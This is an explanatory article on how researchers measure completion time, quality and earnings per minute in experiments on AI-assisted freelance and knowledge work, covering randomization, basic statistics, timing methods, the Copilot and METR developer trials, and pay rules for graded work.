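# Measuring completion time and earnings per minute in AI-assisted freelance and knowledge work

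## What a task-level study is

A task-level study is an experiment in which researchers pay people to do a defined piece of work, let some of them use an AI tool, and compare their results with those of people who worked without one. The task usually takes an hour or less, such as writing a press release, running a statistical test, or changing a screen in an app. Researchers record how long each person took and how good the result was, and some also calculate each person's earnings per minute. These experiments have multiplied since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists use their results to forecast AI's effects on whole economies.

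*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an experiment with 300 professional translators from the freelance website Fiverr, split evenly between Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. Each was paid a fee to translate six short texts from English, one of which was a parliamentary question of fewer than a hundred words about a poor harvest in eastern England. Everyone translated the first text alone. For the other five, translators were randomly assigned to work either with one of thirteen AI models, as the AI-assisted group, or alone, as the human-only baseline. Three experienced translators then graded each translation on a seven-point scale, and participants earned a bonus for every one that scored high enough.

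### From recruitment to comparison

Researchers first recruit participants, and this choice determines whom the findings describe. Merali recruited participants on Fiverr and Freelancer, a similar marketplace. Many teams instead use survey panels, whose members have signed up to answer questionnaires for money. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, through the panel company Prolific.

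The researchers then screen applicants. Merali's translators needed at least a year of professional experience and paid translation work within the past year, and they had to agree to let the researcher monitor their use of the AI. Everyone translated the first text without help, and Merali dropped the later results of anyone who did it badly. That text also gave a measure of each person's skill without AI. In a 2025 follow-up with consultants, data analysts and managers, which has the same main title as the translation paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali turned away about 90% of applicants.

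After random assignment, the participants do the work while a timer runs. The timer may be hidden from them, as in the experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, or a moderator may start and stop it. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) used a moderator in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, which tested an AI tool made by Figma, a design software company. Their participants had to edit a mock social media app until it matched a picture, and the moderator stopped the timer only after checking the match.

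That check is one way of dealing with quality, because nobody finishes until the work is right. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports another, in which the researchers threw out wrong and poor answers before comparing times. When work can be better or worse without being simply right or wrong, as with translation, researchers hire graders. Noy and Zhang used experienced professionals from the participant's own occupation and did not tell them which texts came from people who had ChatGPT, since a grader who knows may mark a text up or down. Three graders saw each text. Their grades had a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so a single grade is unreliable and the average of three is more reliable.

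Most studies pay more for higher-graded work, because a flat fee encourages participants to finish as fast as possible, with or without a chatbot. Merali paid $10 for completing all six texts acceptably and $2 more for each text with an average grade of 6 or above. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) offered Spanish-speaking participants up to 25,000 pesos in supermarket gift cards, and nothing extra for very poor work.

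The last step is to compare the groups. A study that records time, grades, pay and satisfaction for several subgroups allows dozens of possible comparisons, and a few will look impressive by luck, which can mislead the researchers. Careful researchers therefore preregister, which means they file their main measure and method of analysis in a public registry before they collect any data. Merali did this, as did Noy and Zhang.

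### Why chance decides who gets the AI

If Merali had let the translators choose whether to use the chatbot, those who chose it might have been younger, quicker at typing or more used to time pressure. They would probably have finished sooner even without it, and nobody could separate their own speed from the chatbot's effect. Recording age and typing speed would help only with the differences the researcher thought to measure.

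A coin toss ignores all of these traits. With enough people, it divides fast and slow, keen and reluctant translators about evenly between the two groups, and it also balances traits that nobody recorded. If the groups then differ in minutes or grades by more than luck would explain, the remaining explanation is what the researcher changed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such experiments, even calls random assignment the only credible way to estimate the causal effect of making AI available.

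Small studies can improve on a plain coin toss. Stewart and colleagues had only 50 product designers and 50 product managers, so they randomized within each occupation and got exactly 25 of each in both groups. (All four authors work for Figma, which sells the tool under test. An outside research firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.)

Randomization makes the groups comparable at assignment, but the comparison can still go wrong afterwards. If only the AI-assisted group has to open a new account and read instructions, the experiment measures the effect of that extra work along with the effect of the chatbot. Noy and Zhang dealt with this by telling the other group to register for Overleaf, an unrelated text editor. Dropout can also bias the comparison. In the same experiment, 11% of the group with ChatGPT left early, against 6% of the group without it, and a group that lost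 its slowest people would look faster than it was. Noy and Zhang could compare each remaining person's second task with their first, which everyone had done before the AI was introduced, and they also recalculated their estimates to allow for the uneven dropout.

Some participants never use the AI they were offered, and others who weren't offered one use it secretly. The standard practice is to compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used AI, because comparing users with non-users would bring back self-selection. This intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of *offering* the tool, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it.

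### The statistics in plain words

Suppose five translators take 6, 7, 8, 9 and 30 minutes to translate the same text, and the slowest one stopped to answer the phone. The mean, or average, is 12 minutes, longer than four of the five took. The median, the middle value when the times are in order, is 8 minutes. The phone call raised the mean but did not change the median.

The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around the average. To find it, researchers subtract the average from each time, square the differences, add them, divide by one less than the number of people, and take the square root. For these five translators it is about 10 minutes. Researchers often express gains in quality in standard deviations too, because a point on a seven-point scale has no natural size. A gain of half a standard deviation means the average grade rose by half the typical spread of grades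 among submissions.

The standard error measures how much the average would vary if the researchers repeated the study with new samples of people. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. With a standard deviation of 10 minutes and 100 translators, the standard error is 1 minute, and cutting it in half would take 400 translators. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, explains that the standard deviation describes the dispersion of the data, while the standard error describes the precision of the mean. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews*, a tutorial for researchers who pool the results of many studies, lists confusing the two among the most common data entry errors.

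Suppose 100 translators with a chatbot average 8 minutes and another 100 without one average 12, each average having a standard error of 1 minute. The gap is 4 minutes, with a standard error of about 1.4. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side, from 1.2 to 6.8 minutes. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true gap. A wide interval means the study was too small to estimate the effect precisely.

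The p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large if the chatbot made no difference. Here that probability is about 5 in 1,000, so p = 0.005. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, though *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the threshold at 0.005 for new claims about AI. An effect can be small even when the p-value is small. A large p-value does not show that there is no effect, since a small study can easily miss a real one. The p-value is also not the probability that the tool is useless. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that even people with advanced statistical training make these mistakes.

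Claims that AI helps one group more than another need particular care because few experiments have enough people to test them. Testing for a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as testing for a single effect of the same size.

Percentages can mislead because the same speedup can be reported as two different figures. If a task that took 10 minutes now takes 8, time per task falls by 20%, while tasks completed per hour rise by 25%, from 6 to 7.5.

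Logarithms remove this lopsidedness because they turn ratios into differences. Going from 10 to 8 lowers the natural logarithm by 0.223, and going back raises it by the same amount. *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* proposes reporting this difference directly, as a change of 22.3 "log-percent". Most researchers instead convert a difference of *b* in log time to a percentage change of 100 × (e^*b* − 1), so −0.223 becomes −20%. The two figures nearly agree for small changes (−0.05 becomes −4.9%) but differ more for large ones (−0.5 becomes −39%).

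Task times also suit this treatment because they cannot fall below zero, a few people always take very long, and anything that slows a person down tends to do so in proportion to the length of the job. Data like these often follow a lognormal distribution, and *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide for non-mathematicians, advises expressing effects on such data as ratios. Averaging the logs and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is 9.8 minutes for the five translators. The phone call still affects this figure, but much less than it affects the ordinary average.

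### Three comparisons that look alike

A task-level study compares people working with AI to people working without it, in the same experiment, on the same tasks and under the same pay rule. A good result can be stated in one sentence: for these people and this task, access to this tool changed this outcome by this much compared with working without it. Applying the result to other workers, longer jobs or newer models requires new evidence.

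Headlines often set such results beside a different comparison, in which an AI system works alone and its output is compared with a job that a person finished earlier. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 completed projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, together with the original instructions and the time and price that the professionals reported. AI agents then received the same instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. It measures how often AI can take over a whole job, but not how much faster the freelancer would have been with its help. A tool that fails at every project when left alone may still save its user hours. Merali's follow-up included both comparisons,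 grading what the models wrote by themselves as well as what people wrote with them.

Market data offer another comparison, between people or projects with some connection to AI and those without. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* compares the hourly pay of freelancers who do AI-related work with that of other freelancers, and treats the gap as an effect of AI. That inference is weak because nobody assigned these freelancers to AI work at random, and a skilled programmer who moved into it may have charged more all along. "AI-related" also covers people who build AI systems for clients, not just those who use a chatbot to translate faster. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, likewise looks at the budgets and hours of AI-related projects. Unlike the experiments, market records cover real clients paying real prices over months or years. They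 can show where demand is going, but not how much of any difference in pay AI caused.

### From minutes to money

Completion time alone is a poor measure of an AI tool. A translator can paste a text into a chatbot and submit the output within a minute, but the time saved is worthless if the client sends the text back. Noy and Zhang therefore reported both time and grades. For a fifth of their participants, they also fixed the time at exactly 15 minutes per task, so that any difference in grades could not come from working longer. When time and grades are measured separately, somebody still has to decide whether saving four minutes is worth a grade that is half a point lower. Merali used pay to combine the two. The preregistered main measure in the translation experiment was earnings per minute, the money a person earned divided by the minutes worked. It rises with speed and also with quality,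 because good work earns a bonus. How much quality counts depends on the pay rule the researcher sets. In the translation experiment, the flat fee came to about $1.67 per text and the bonus to $2, so a translator who rushed and slipped from a grade of 6 to a grade of 5 lost more than half of what the text could have paid.

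## Completion time

Earnings per minute depend on how completion time is measured. Suppose a freelance translator opens a job at 9:00, reads the client's brief for 5 minutes, writes a prompt for 3 and waits 2 for the chatbot. After a 10-minute break, the translator spends 15 minutes checking and correcting the draft, then submits it at 9:35. A website that logs when the page opened and when the text arrived records 35 minutes. A researcher who counts only the translator's own work records 23. If the job pays $10, the translator earns 29 cents per minute by the first measure and 43 cents by the second.

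### What each clock counts

Time on page runs from when a participant opens the task to when they submit it. Websites record it automatically, but it includes breaks, which cannot be separated from time spent thinking. Noy and Zhang supplemented it with minute-by-minute snapshots of each text. Elapsed time is the equivalent measure for jobs that involve several programs or last several days.

Active time is hard to observe directly, so researchers estimate it from self-reports, screen recordings or keystroke logs. Self-reported minutes depend on what the instructions tell participants to count. Screen recordings show what people did and when, but somebody has to watch them. Keystroke logs take less work to use, but they miss most of the time a person spends reading.

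| Clock | Reading the brief | Waiting for the AI | Checking its output | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elapsed time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-report | Depends on instructions | Depends on instructions | Depends on instructions | Depends on instructions |
| Screen recording | Yes | Yes, separately | Yes, separately | Yes, separately |
| Keystrokes | Barely | No | Only corrections | No |
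| Active time | Yes | No | Yes | No |

How a study counts waiting time matters most for slow, autonomous tools. *NeuDiff Agent* (2026) evaluates an AI system that processes data from neutron experiments on crystals. It times each run from the user's first question to the final data file, including every wait for the model and its software. The manual reference run took 435 minutes, and five runs with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 86.5 minutes. The paper also splits each total into user time and machine time. A scientist who can do other work while the software runs loses only the user time, but one who needs the file soon cares about the total. Waits of about 20 seconds are too short for much other work, so leaving them out makes a tool look faster than it is.

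Completion time also depends on when the clock stops, and a tool can look fast because somebody else finishes the job later. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes, but that saving disappears once a reader finds the errors.

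Lijo therefore recommends reporting the errors that reach the client alongside the time saved. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task gives the break-even correction time per error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through 3 more errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only when correcting an error takes less than 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes.

Careful checking also limits the speedup from AI. If a task takes *H* minutes by hand, and a person using AI needs *P* minutes to write instructions, *L* to wait and *V* to check, the speedup cannot exceed *H* ÷ (*P* + *L* + *V*), however good the model is. A 90-minute job that needs 4 minutes of instructions, 2 of waiting and 24 of checking can be done at most three times as fast.

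### Time limits and unfinished tasks

Many studies set a time limit, and some participants run out of time or give up. Dropping these participants and averaging the rest is the simplest approach, but it biases the comparison.

Suppose five people without AI would need 40, 50, 55, 80 and 100 minutes, and five people with it would need 30, 40, 45, 55 and 70. AI lowers the average from 65 minutes to 48, a saving of 26%. If a study imposes a 60-minute limit and counts only the people who finish, the averages become about 48 and 42.5 minutes. The saving shrinks to 12% because the limit removes two slow people from the group without AI and only one from the group with it. Recording everyone who ran out of time as 60 minutes raises the saving only to 13%. The medians of all five people in each group, 55 and 45 minutes, are the same with or without the limit, because the middle person in each group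 finished.

The bias can also make the AI look better than it is, if the group using it loses more of its slowest people than the other group does. Readers therefore need to know what share of each group finished, as well as the completion times.

Some studies have good reasons to analyze only the participants who finished, but their results then describe only those people. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested an interface for running several coding agents at once. Its breakdown of task times covers the participants who completed all 12 tasks both with and without the interface. They averaged 12.4 minutes per task with it and 15.9 without. These figures cannot show whether the interface helped the people who struggled most.

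### Very long times

Suppose now that everybody finishes. Five people without AI take 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 minutes. Five people with AI each need 20% less time, or 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 minutes, but the last one goes out for two hours with the clock running, so that person's recorded time is 152 minutes.

The average time is 48 minutes with AI and 30 without, so the tool appears to make people 60% slower. The medians are 24 and 30 minutes, which gives the correct 20% saving. The average log time is 0.088 higher with AI, which converts to 100 × (e^0.088 − 1), or 9% slower. Because one extreme time can reverse the result even with logs, careful researchers also check whether their findings hold without the extreme cases.

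The right summary of completion times depends on its purpose, even when all the times are accurate. Suppose AI turns a 10-minute task into a 15-minute one and a 100-minute task into an 80-minute one. The average of the two ratios, 1.5 and 0.8, is 1.15, or 15% slower. The geometric mean, which corresponds to an analysis of log times, gives 10% slower. Total time falls from 110 minutes to 95, a 14% reduction. The first two summaries weight the tasks equally, while the last weights each task by its time without AI. Lijo prefers the last because managers who ask about time saved usually mean total hours. An analysis of log times can also estimate the change in total hours, but only if AI leaves the relative spread of times about the same.

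### The GitHub Copilot experiment

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), an early and much-cited study, used the simplest of these methods, comparing the average elapsed times of participants who finished. It tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The experiment ran in May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on general sale. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

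The researchers posted a job on Upwork, sent 166 offers and hired the 95 programmers who accepted. Most were between 25 and 34 and lived in India or Pakistan. They had six years of coding experience on average, and their median income was between $10,000 and $19,000 a year. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Both groups could search the web.

The task was to write a small JavaScript HTTP server, a program that returns files on request. The clock started when each participant's private copy of a starter project was created, and stopped when the participant first submitted code that passed all twelve automatic tests. The measured time includes reading the brief and any breaks. The researchers did not assess the quality of the code in any other way.

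In each group, 35 people completed the task. The group with Copilot averaged 71 minutes and the group without it averaged 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval: 21% to 89%). Peng and colleagues described this as "55.8% faster", although speed in the usual sense more than doubled.

The interval is wide because the groups were small and the times varied a lot. Four people, all in the group without Copilot, took more than 300 minutes, and the researchers report that the result holds without them. The pay rule may have lengthened such times. Participants earned $160 for finishing within 30 minutes, and the amount fell in steps to $20 for anything over 150 minutes. Anyone past that mark had no financial reason to hurry, and the recorded time did not separate work from breaks.

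The averages exclude participants who did not finish, about 22% of the Copilot group and 30% of the other group. If most of them were slow, as seems likely, the experiment somewhat understated Copilot's benefit. The more important limit is the task, a toy server with twelve visible tests. An AI tool should do well on a short, familiar, self-contained problem like this.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a trial designed around people's ordinary work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who maintain open-source software and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

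Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke up large ones so that most would take two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

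Randomizing tasks meant that each developer worked under both conditions. This removes most of the influence of differences in speed between programmers, which would otherwise hide the effect of AI in a sample of 16. Fixing the task list beforehand also prevented an error common in studies that count output. If a programmer using AI wrote longer code or split one change into three, this would be counted as higher productivity in such a study.

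Developers reported their own active minutes separately for the work up to submitting a change and for any further work after another developer reviewed it. Including the time after review catches some of the errors that timing only up to submission would miss. Post-review work averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

#### The result

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. In an update the following February, METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were further off than the developers, with 34 economists predicting a 39% time saving and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%.

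Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation:

log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + ε

*T* is the time a task took, and *AI* equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which measures the task's difficulty, and ε covers everything else. The coefficient β is the difference in log time between tasks where AI was allowed and tasks where it wasn't, so the percentage change is again 100 × (e^β − 1). A 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The interval for β is symmetric, from 0.02 to 0.33, but converting its ends to percentages gives the published interval of 2% to 39%, which extends further above 19% than below it.

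Including the forecast mattered because chance had put slightly harder tasks in the group that allowed AI. Developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Comparing average times without adjusting for this difference gives a slowdown of 34%. When Lijo reanalyzed the same 246 tasks, the adjusted slowdown was 19% or 24%, depending on how the effect is summarized. Lijo also calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because developers did each task only once, so nobody knows how long it would have taken under the other condition.

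#### Could the measurement be wrong?

Self-reported minutes are a weakness because developers might log time differently when using AI, so Becker and colleagues compared the reports with screen recordings. On the recorded tasks, the slowdown was 25% by video length and 24% by the developers' own figures.

The researchers also labeled 143 hours of video by hand, in steps of about ten seconds, and analyzed the 74 recordings that passed their quality checks. With AI allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 4% waiting for it. The instructions gave no rule for counting waiting time, but 4% is too little to explain a 19% slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, which means that much of the time they spent prompting and reading produced nothing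 they kept.

Unfinished tasks do not explain the slowdown either. The developers failed to complete 7 tasks without AI and 6 with it. They also chose to drop 24, most often because the task proved too hard. Among developers who finished everything they had agreed to do, the slowdown was 21%. Another 27 tasks had not gone through review when the study ended, so the researchers filled in the average review time for each group. As a test, they assumed an extra hour for the missing reviews in one group and none in the other. The slowdown was then 14% or 23%, depending on which group received the hour.

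Other doubts are harder to settle. The developers' hourly wage gave them no reason to rush, unlike the pay scale in the Copilot experiment. Becker and colleagues argued that a bonus per task would have encouraged developers to split up their work or lower their standards. The study also had only sixteen developers, and an analysis that allows for having drawn different developers gives a somewhat wider interval. Since the main interval starts at a 2% slowdown, the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is moderate, while the evidence against a 20% saving is much stronger.

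#### Reported savings and reported minutes

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual task times, and their logged minutes agreed with the recordings. They misjudged only how much AI changed their completion times. To judge the time saved, a person must estimate how long the same task would have taken without AI, which a log can't show. Work with AI may also feel faster because it feels easier. Some developers said it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

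People sometimes underestimate how much time AI saves. Participants in the study by Peng and colleagues guessed, on average, that Copilot increased productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. Participants in METR's trial made the opposite error, so no standard discount can correct survey answers. In a May 2026 survey report, METR (2026) cited the gap of about 40 percentage points between estimated and measured effects in its trial as a reason to doubt such answers. METR's staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group in the survey, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

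The 19% figure comes from early 2025. Most of the tasks date from that February and March, and the models of late 2026 can do far more. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the models had become much more capable since February. The setting also put the AI at a disadvantage, because the developers already knew their large, mature projects thoroughly. METR has since rerun the trial with newer tools, though by then many developers were unwilling to work without AI. The 2025 result remains useful mainly as evidence that skilled people can use a tool for dozens of hours and still misjudge whether it saves them time.

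### Timing people who run agents in parallel

All of these experiments assume that a person does one task at a time. That was nearly true in early 2025, because the AI usually answered within seconds or a couple of minutes. But an agent may run for an hour while its user does something else.

If a programmer spends 10 minutes giving an agent instructions for task A, writes task B by hand for 50 minutes, and then checks the agent's work on A for 15 minutes, the elapsed time is 75 minutes for A and 50 for B. These add up to 125 minutes, although the programmer worked for only 75. In an experiment that allowed AI for A but not for B, comparing elapsed times would also be misleading, because the agent's running time would make A look slow while the benefit of the time it freed would go to B.

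METR had this problem in its rerun. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) wrote that their time measurements were unreliable for developers who used several agents at once. Some participants told METR that they found it hard to report how long a task took because they often did unrelated work while the agent ran.

Heavy users now run agents in parallel all day. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) measured how long Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran for the company's own employees. On June 11, 2026, the median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, they ran for about 71 hours per day, the equivalent of roughly three agents running around the clock. Timing work with a stopwatch may still work tolerably well for the median employee.

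#### Counting only human minutes

One fix is to measure only the person's active time and ignore the agent's. In the example, A then takes 25 minutes and B takes 50, which correctly add up to 75. However, active time is hard to observe. In a February analysis of its own staff's conversations with coding agents, METR (2026) divided each day into 10-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents. This method is easy to apply and avoids double counting, but it is crude. A five-second message counts as 10 minutes, while half an hour spent reading the agent's code counts as zero. The daily total is also easier to defend than any division of it among tasks.

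Even a careful count of active minutes leaves out the time lost to switching between tasks. *ParallelPilot* divided each task at the moment the participant first launched an agent. About three quarters of the time came after the launch, when people were monitoring the agents or starting more of them. Someone watching four agents is working, but that time can't be assigned exactly to any one task.

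Researchers can also give everyone the same working time and measure how much they accomplish. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, every participant had eight hours of active time to make the same program run faster. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Everyone worked on a single task, so overlapping jobs could not distort the time measurements. Because both groups had AI, the pilot measures how much the newer model added, but not how much either model helped compared with working without AI. The method also needs a task with a numerical score, so it suits improving program speed better than writing a press release.

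#### Counting a day's output

The other fix is to count what a person finishes in a day instead of measuring time per task. Overlap between tasks then stops mattering, because an hour saved on one task allows more progress on another. Researchers would have to randomize AI access by person or by day rather than by task, since the tasks within a day affect each other.

Existing studies of this kind mostly use company records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one firm and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague reviews. Between the baseline and April 2026, the average developer's pull requests per month rose from 21 to 43, while active days per month rose only from 14 to 15, so the extra working time cannot explain the doubling.

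AI may not have caused all of the increase, however. The researchers compared each developer before and after adopting AI and found an immediate jump of 0.31 in log pull requests, or 36%. After they allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the jump was 0.14, or 15%. The effect of adoption is hard to separate from other changes at the firm.

Pull request counts also treat large and trivial changes alike, a problem that METR's fixed task list avoided. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI assistants and agents, coding productivity rose, but output of finished software rose by less. With agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. A freelancer who counts output should therefore count the jobs that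 clients accept, since a draft returned for corrections still needs hours of work.

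## Earnings per minute

Counting only accepted jobs takes some account of quality, but it treats a barely acceptable job and an excellent one alike. Earnings per minute can distinguish between them because researchers decide in advance how many dollars each level of quality is worth. The measured rate then depends on that pay rule, who grades the work and how researchers average the results.

### The formulas

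For a submission with base pay *B*, quality bonus *Q* and completion time *T* in minutes, earnings per minute (EPM) and total earnings per minute (TEPM) are:

EPM = *B* ÷ *T*

TEPM = (*B* + *Q*) ÷ *T*

Merali used both measures in the experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers. Participants earned $15 for any submission graded at least 2 out of 7, and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more. In the translation experiment, Merali's "earnings per minute" already included the bonuses, so it corresponds to TEPM.

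When base pay is fixed, EPM adds no information beyond completion time. A consultant who finishes in 20 minutes earns $0.75 per minute and one who finishes in 10 earns $1.50, regardless of the quality of their reports. Merali describes EPM as "functionally the inverse of time taken". EPM is easier to compare with wages than completion time is, but a shorter time and a higher EPM in the same study count as one piece of evidence.

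Quality affects earnings only through the pay rule. If a consultant takes 20 minutes and gets a grade of 4, TEPM is $0.75. A grade of 5 in the same time doubles it to $1.50, but a grade of 7 raises it no further. A tool that lifted many reports from 4 to 5 would therefore seem to double productivity, while one that turned good reports into excellent ones would have no effect on TEPM. If the consultant spent 20 more minutes to raise the grade from 4 to 5, TEPM would stay at $0.75.

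Earnings also depend on the pay rule. Noy and Zhang paid some participants $1 per grade point, a linear rule, and paid others the same plus $3 for a grade of 6 or 7, which they called a convex rule. The table shows what one submission earns under each rule, excluding the $10 participants received for taking part.

| Grade out of 7 | Merali's rule for consultants | Linear rule | Convex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
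| 1 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $15 | $2 | $2 |
| 3 | $15 | $3 | $3 |
| 4 | $15 | $4 | $4 |
| 5 | $30 | $5 | $5 |
| 6 | $30 | $6 | $9 |
| 7 | $30 | $7 | $10 |

If completion time stays the same, a rise from 4 to 5 doubles earnings under Merali's rule and adds 25% under the other two. A rise from 5 to 6 adds nothing under Merali's rule, 20% under the linear rule and 80% under the convex one. No rule is correct for all work. Merali's fits clients who pay extra for work that needs no further attention, while the convex rule fits markets that reward only the best work. How well a TEPM result applies to a particular kind of job depends on how closely its rule matches the way that job's clients pay.

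### Grading

The choice of graders matters when one grade point can double a person's pay. For the consultants' experiment, Merali hired graders with more than five years of experience in the relevant field. The translation graders went through stricter vetting than the participants, and Merali monitored how they graded sample texts. Noy and Zhang asked their graders to treat each text as if they had come across it at work.

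Expert graders cost more, so a study can hire fewer of them. Before their experiment, Noy and Zhang compared two options in the *Experimental Design Details* they filed with the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials (the AEA RCT Registry). They could afford about two graders per text from Upwork, or four to five from the survey panel Prolific. They planned to try both and check whether graders spent about five minutes on each text and how well the graders agreed with each other.

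Blind grading hides who had access to AI, but graders may recognize a chatbot's style and score the text higher or lower because of it.

Graders also need a reason to read carefully. Noy and Zhang paid them $16 for a session of up to 14 texts, plus up to $8 depending on how closely their grades tracked those of others who graded the same texts. Graders of the translations could double their pay by staying close to the average grade. Careful reading helps a grader agree with other careful readers, but so does avoiding extreme grades. A grader who admires an unusual translation might therefore hesitate to give it a 7.

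The benefit of averaging several grades depends on how well the graders agree. If any two graders' grades have a correlation of *r*, the average of *k* graders' grades has a reliability of *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is the expected correlation between that average and the average from another *k* graders. With Noy and Zhang's correlation of 0.44, the reliability is 0.70 for three graders and 0.80 for five.

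Averaging grades works less well near a threshold. If three graders give a translation 7, 6 and 4, the average is 5.67, and the translator misses the $2 bonus for reaching 6. If the harshest grader had given a 5, the average would have been 6, and the pay for that text would have risen from about $1.67 to $3.67. Under a linear rule of $1 per point, the same change would have added 33 cents. With random assignment and blind grading, chance differences in grading should affect both groups alike, but these differences make earnings noisier than grades, so a study needs more participants to detect an effect.

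Some graders are stricter than others. If a strict grader received more texts from the AI-assisted group, that group's earnings would fall for a reason unrelated to the quality of its work. In their preregistered analysis plan, the AEA RCT Registry's *Planned Analyses*, Noy and Zhang proposed subtracting each grader's average from that grader's marks before calculating earnings per minute.

### Averaging the rates

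After settling grades and pay, researchers still have to combine each group's earnings into one figure. The two obvious ways to do this can give very different answers. In this example, everyone earns $15 for an acceptable submission.

| | Human-only time | Human-only EPM | AI-assisted time | AI-assisted EPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest worker | 10 min | $1.50 | 5 min | $3.00 |
| Middle worker | 20 min | $0.75 | 20 min | $0.75 |
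| Slowest worker | 30 min | $0.50 | 35 min | $0.43 |
| Mean of individual rates | | $0.92 | | $1.39 |
| Ratio of totals | | $0.75 | | $0.75 |

Each group earns $45 in 60 minutes, so the ratio of totals is $0.75 per minute in both, but the mean of individual rates is 52% higher with AI. The fastest AI-assisted worker is 5 minutes quicker than the fastest human-only worker, and the slowest is 5 minutes slower than the slowest human-only worker. These differences cancel out in total time but not in the mean rate, because going from 10 minutes to 5 adds $1.50 per minute to a worker's rate, while going from 30 minutes to 35 lowers it by only 7 cents.

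The gap arises because, with fixed pay, the mean of individual rates is *B* times the average of 1 ÷ *T*, while the ratio of totals is *B* divided by the average of *T*. The average of 1 ÷ *T* is never smaller than 1 divided by the average of *T*, and the difference usually grows as times become more spread out. A tool that makes completion times more uneven can therefore raise the mean of individual rates without saving any time overall. Averaging the logarithms of the rates, as described earlier for completion times, gives a gain of 20% in this example.

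The ratio of totals measures how much a group earns for each minute it works. An agency that pays for all the hours wants this figure, and it also suits a freelancer whose day mixes quick and slow jobs. Three jobs that pay $45 in total earn $0.75 per minute whether they take 5, 20 and 35 minutes or 10, 20 and 30.

The mean of individual rates is the expected rate of a randomly chosen worker on the task. It also equals the group's earnings per minute if everyone worked the same number of hours at their own pace. In that case, a worker who always finished in 5 minutes would earn $180 in an hour, and the three AI-assisted workers together would earn more than the three without AI.

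The right average depends partly on why the times differ. If some people are consistently faster with AI, the mean of individual rates is a reasonable guide to what a group working equal hours would earn. If the fast worker just got a lucky first draft, that person's next job may take 35 minutes, and the ratio of totals is the better guide. A study with only one AI-assisted task per person cannot distinguish these cases.

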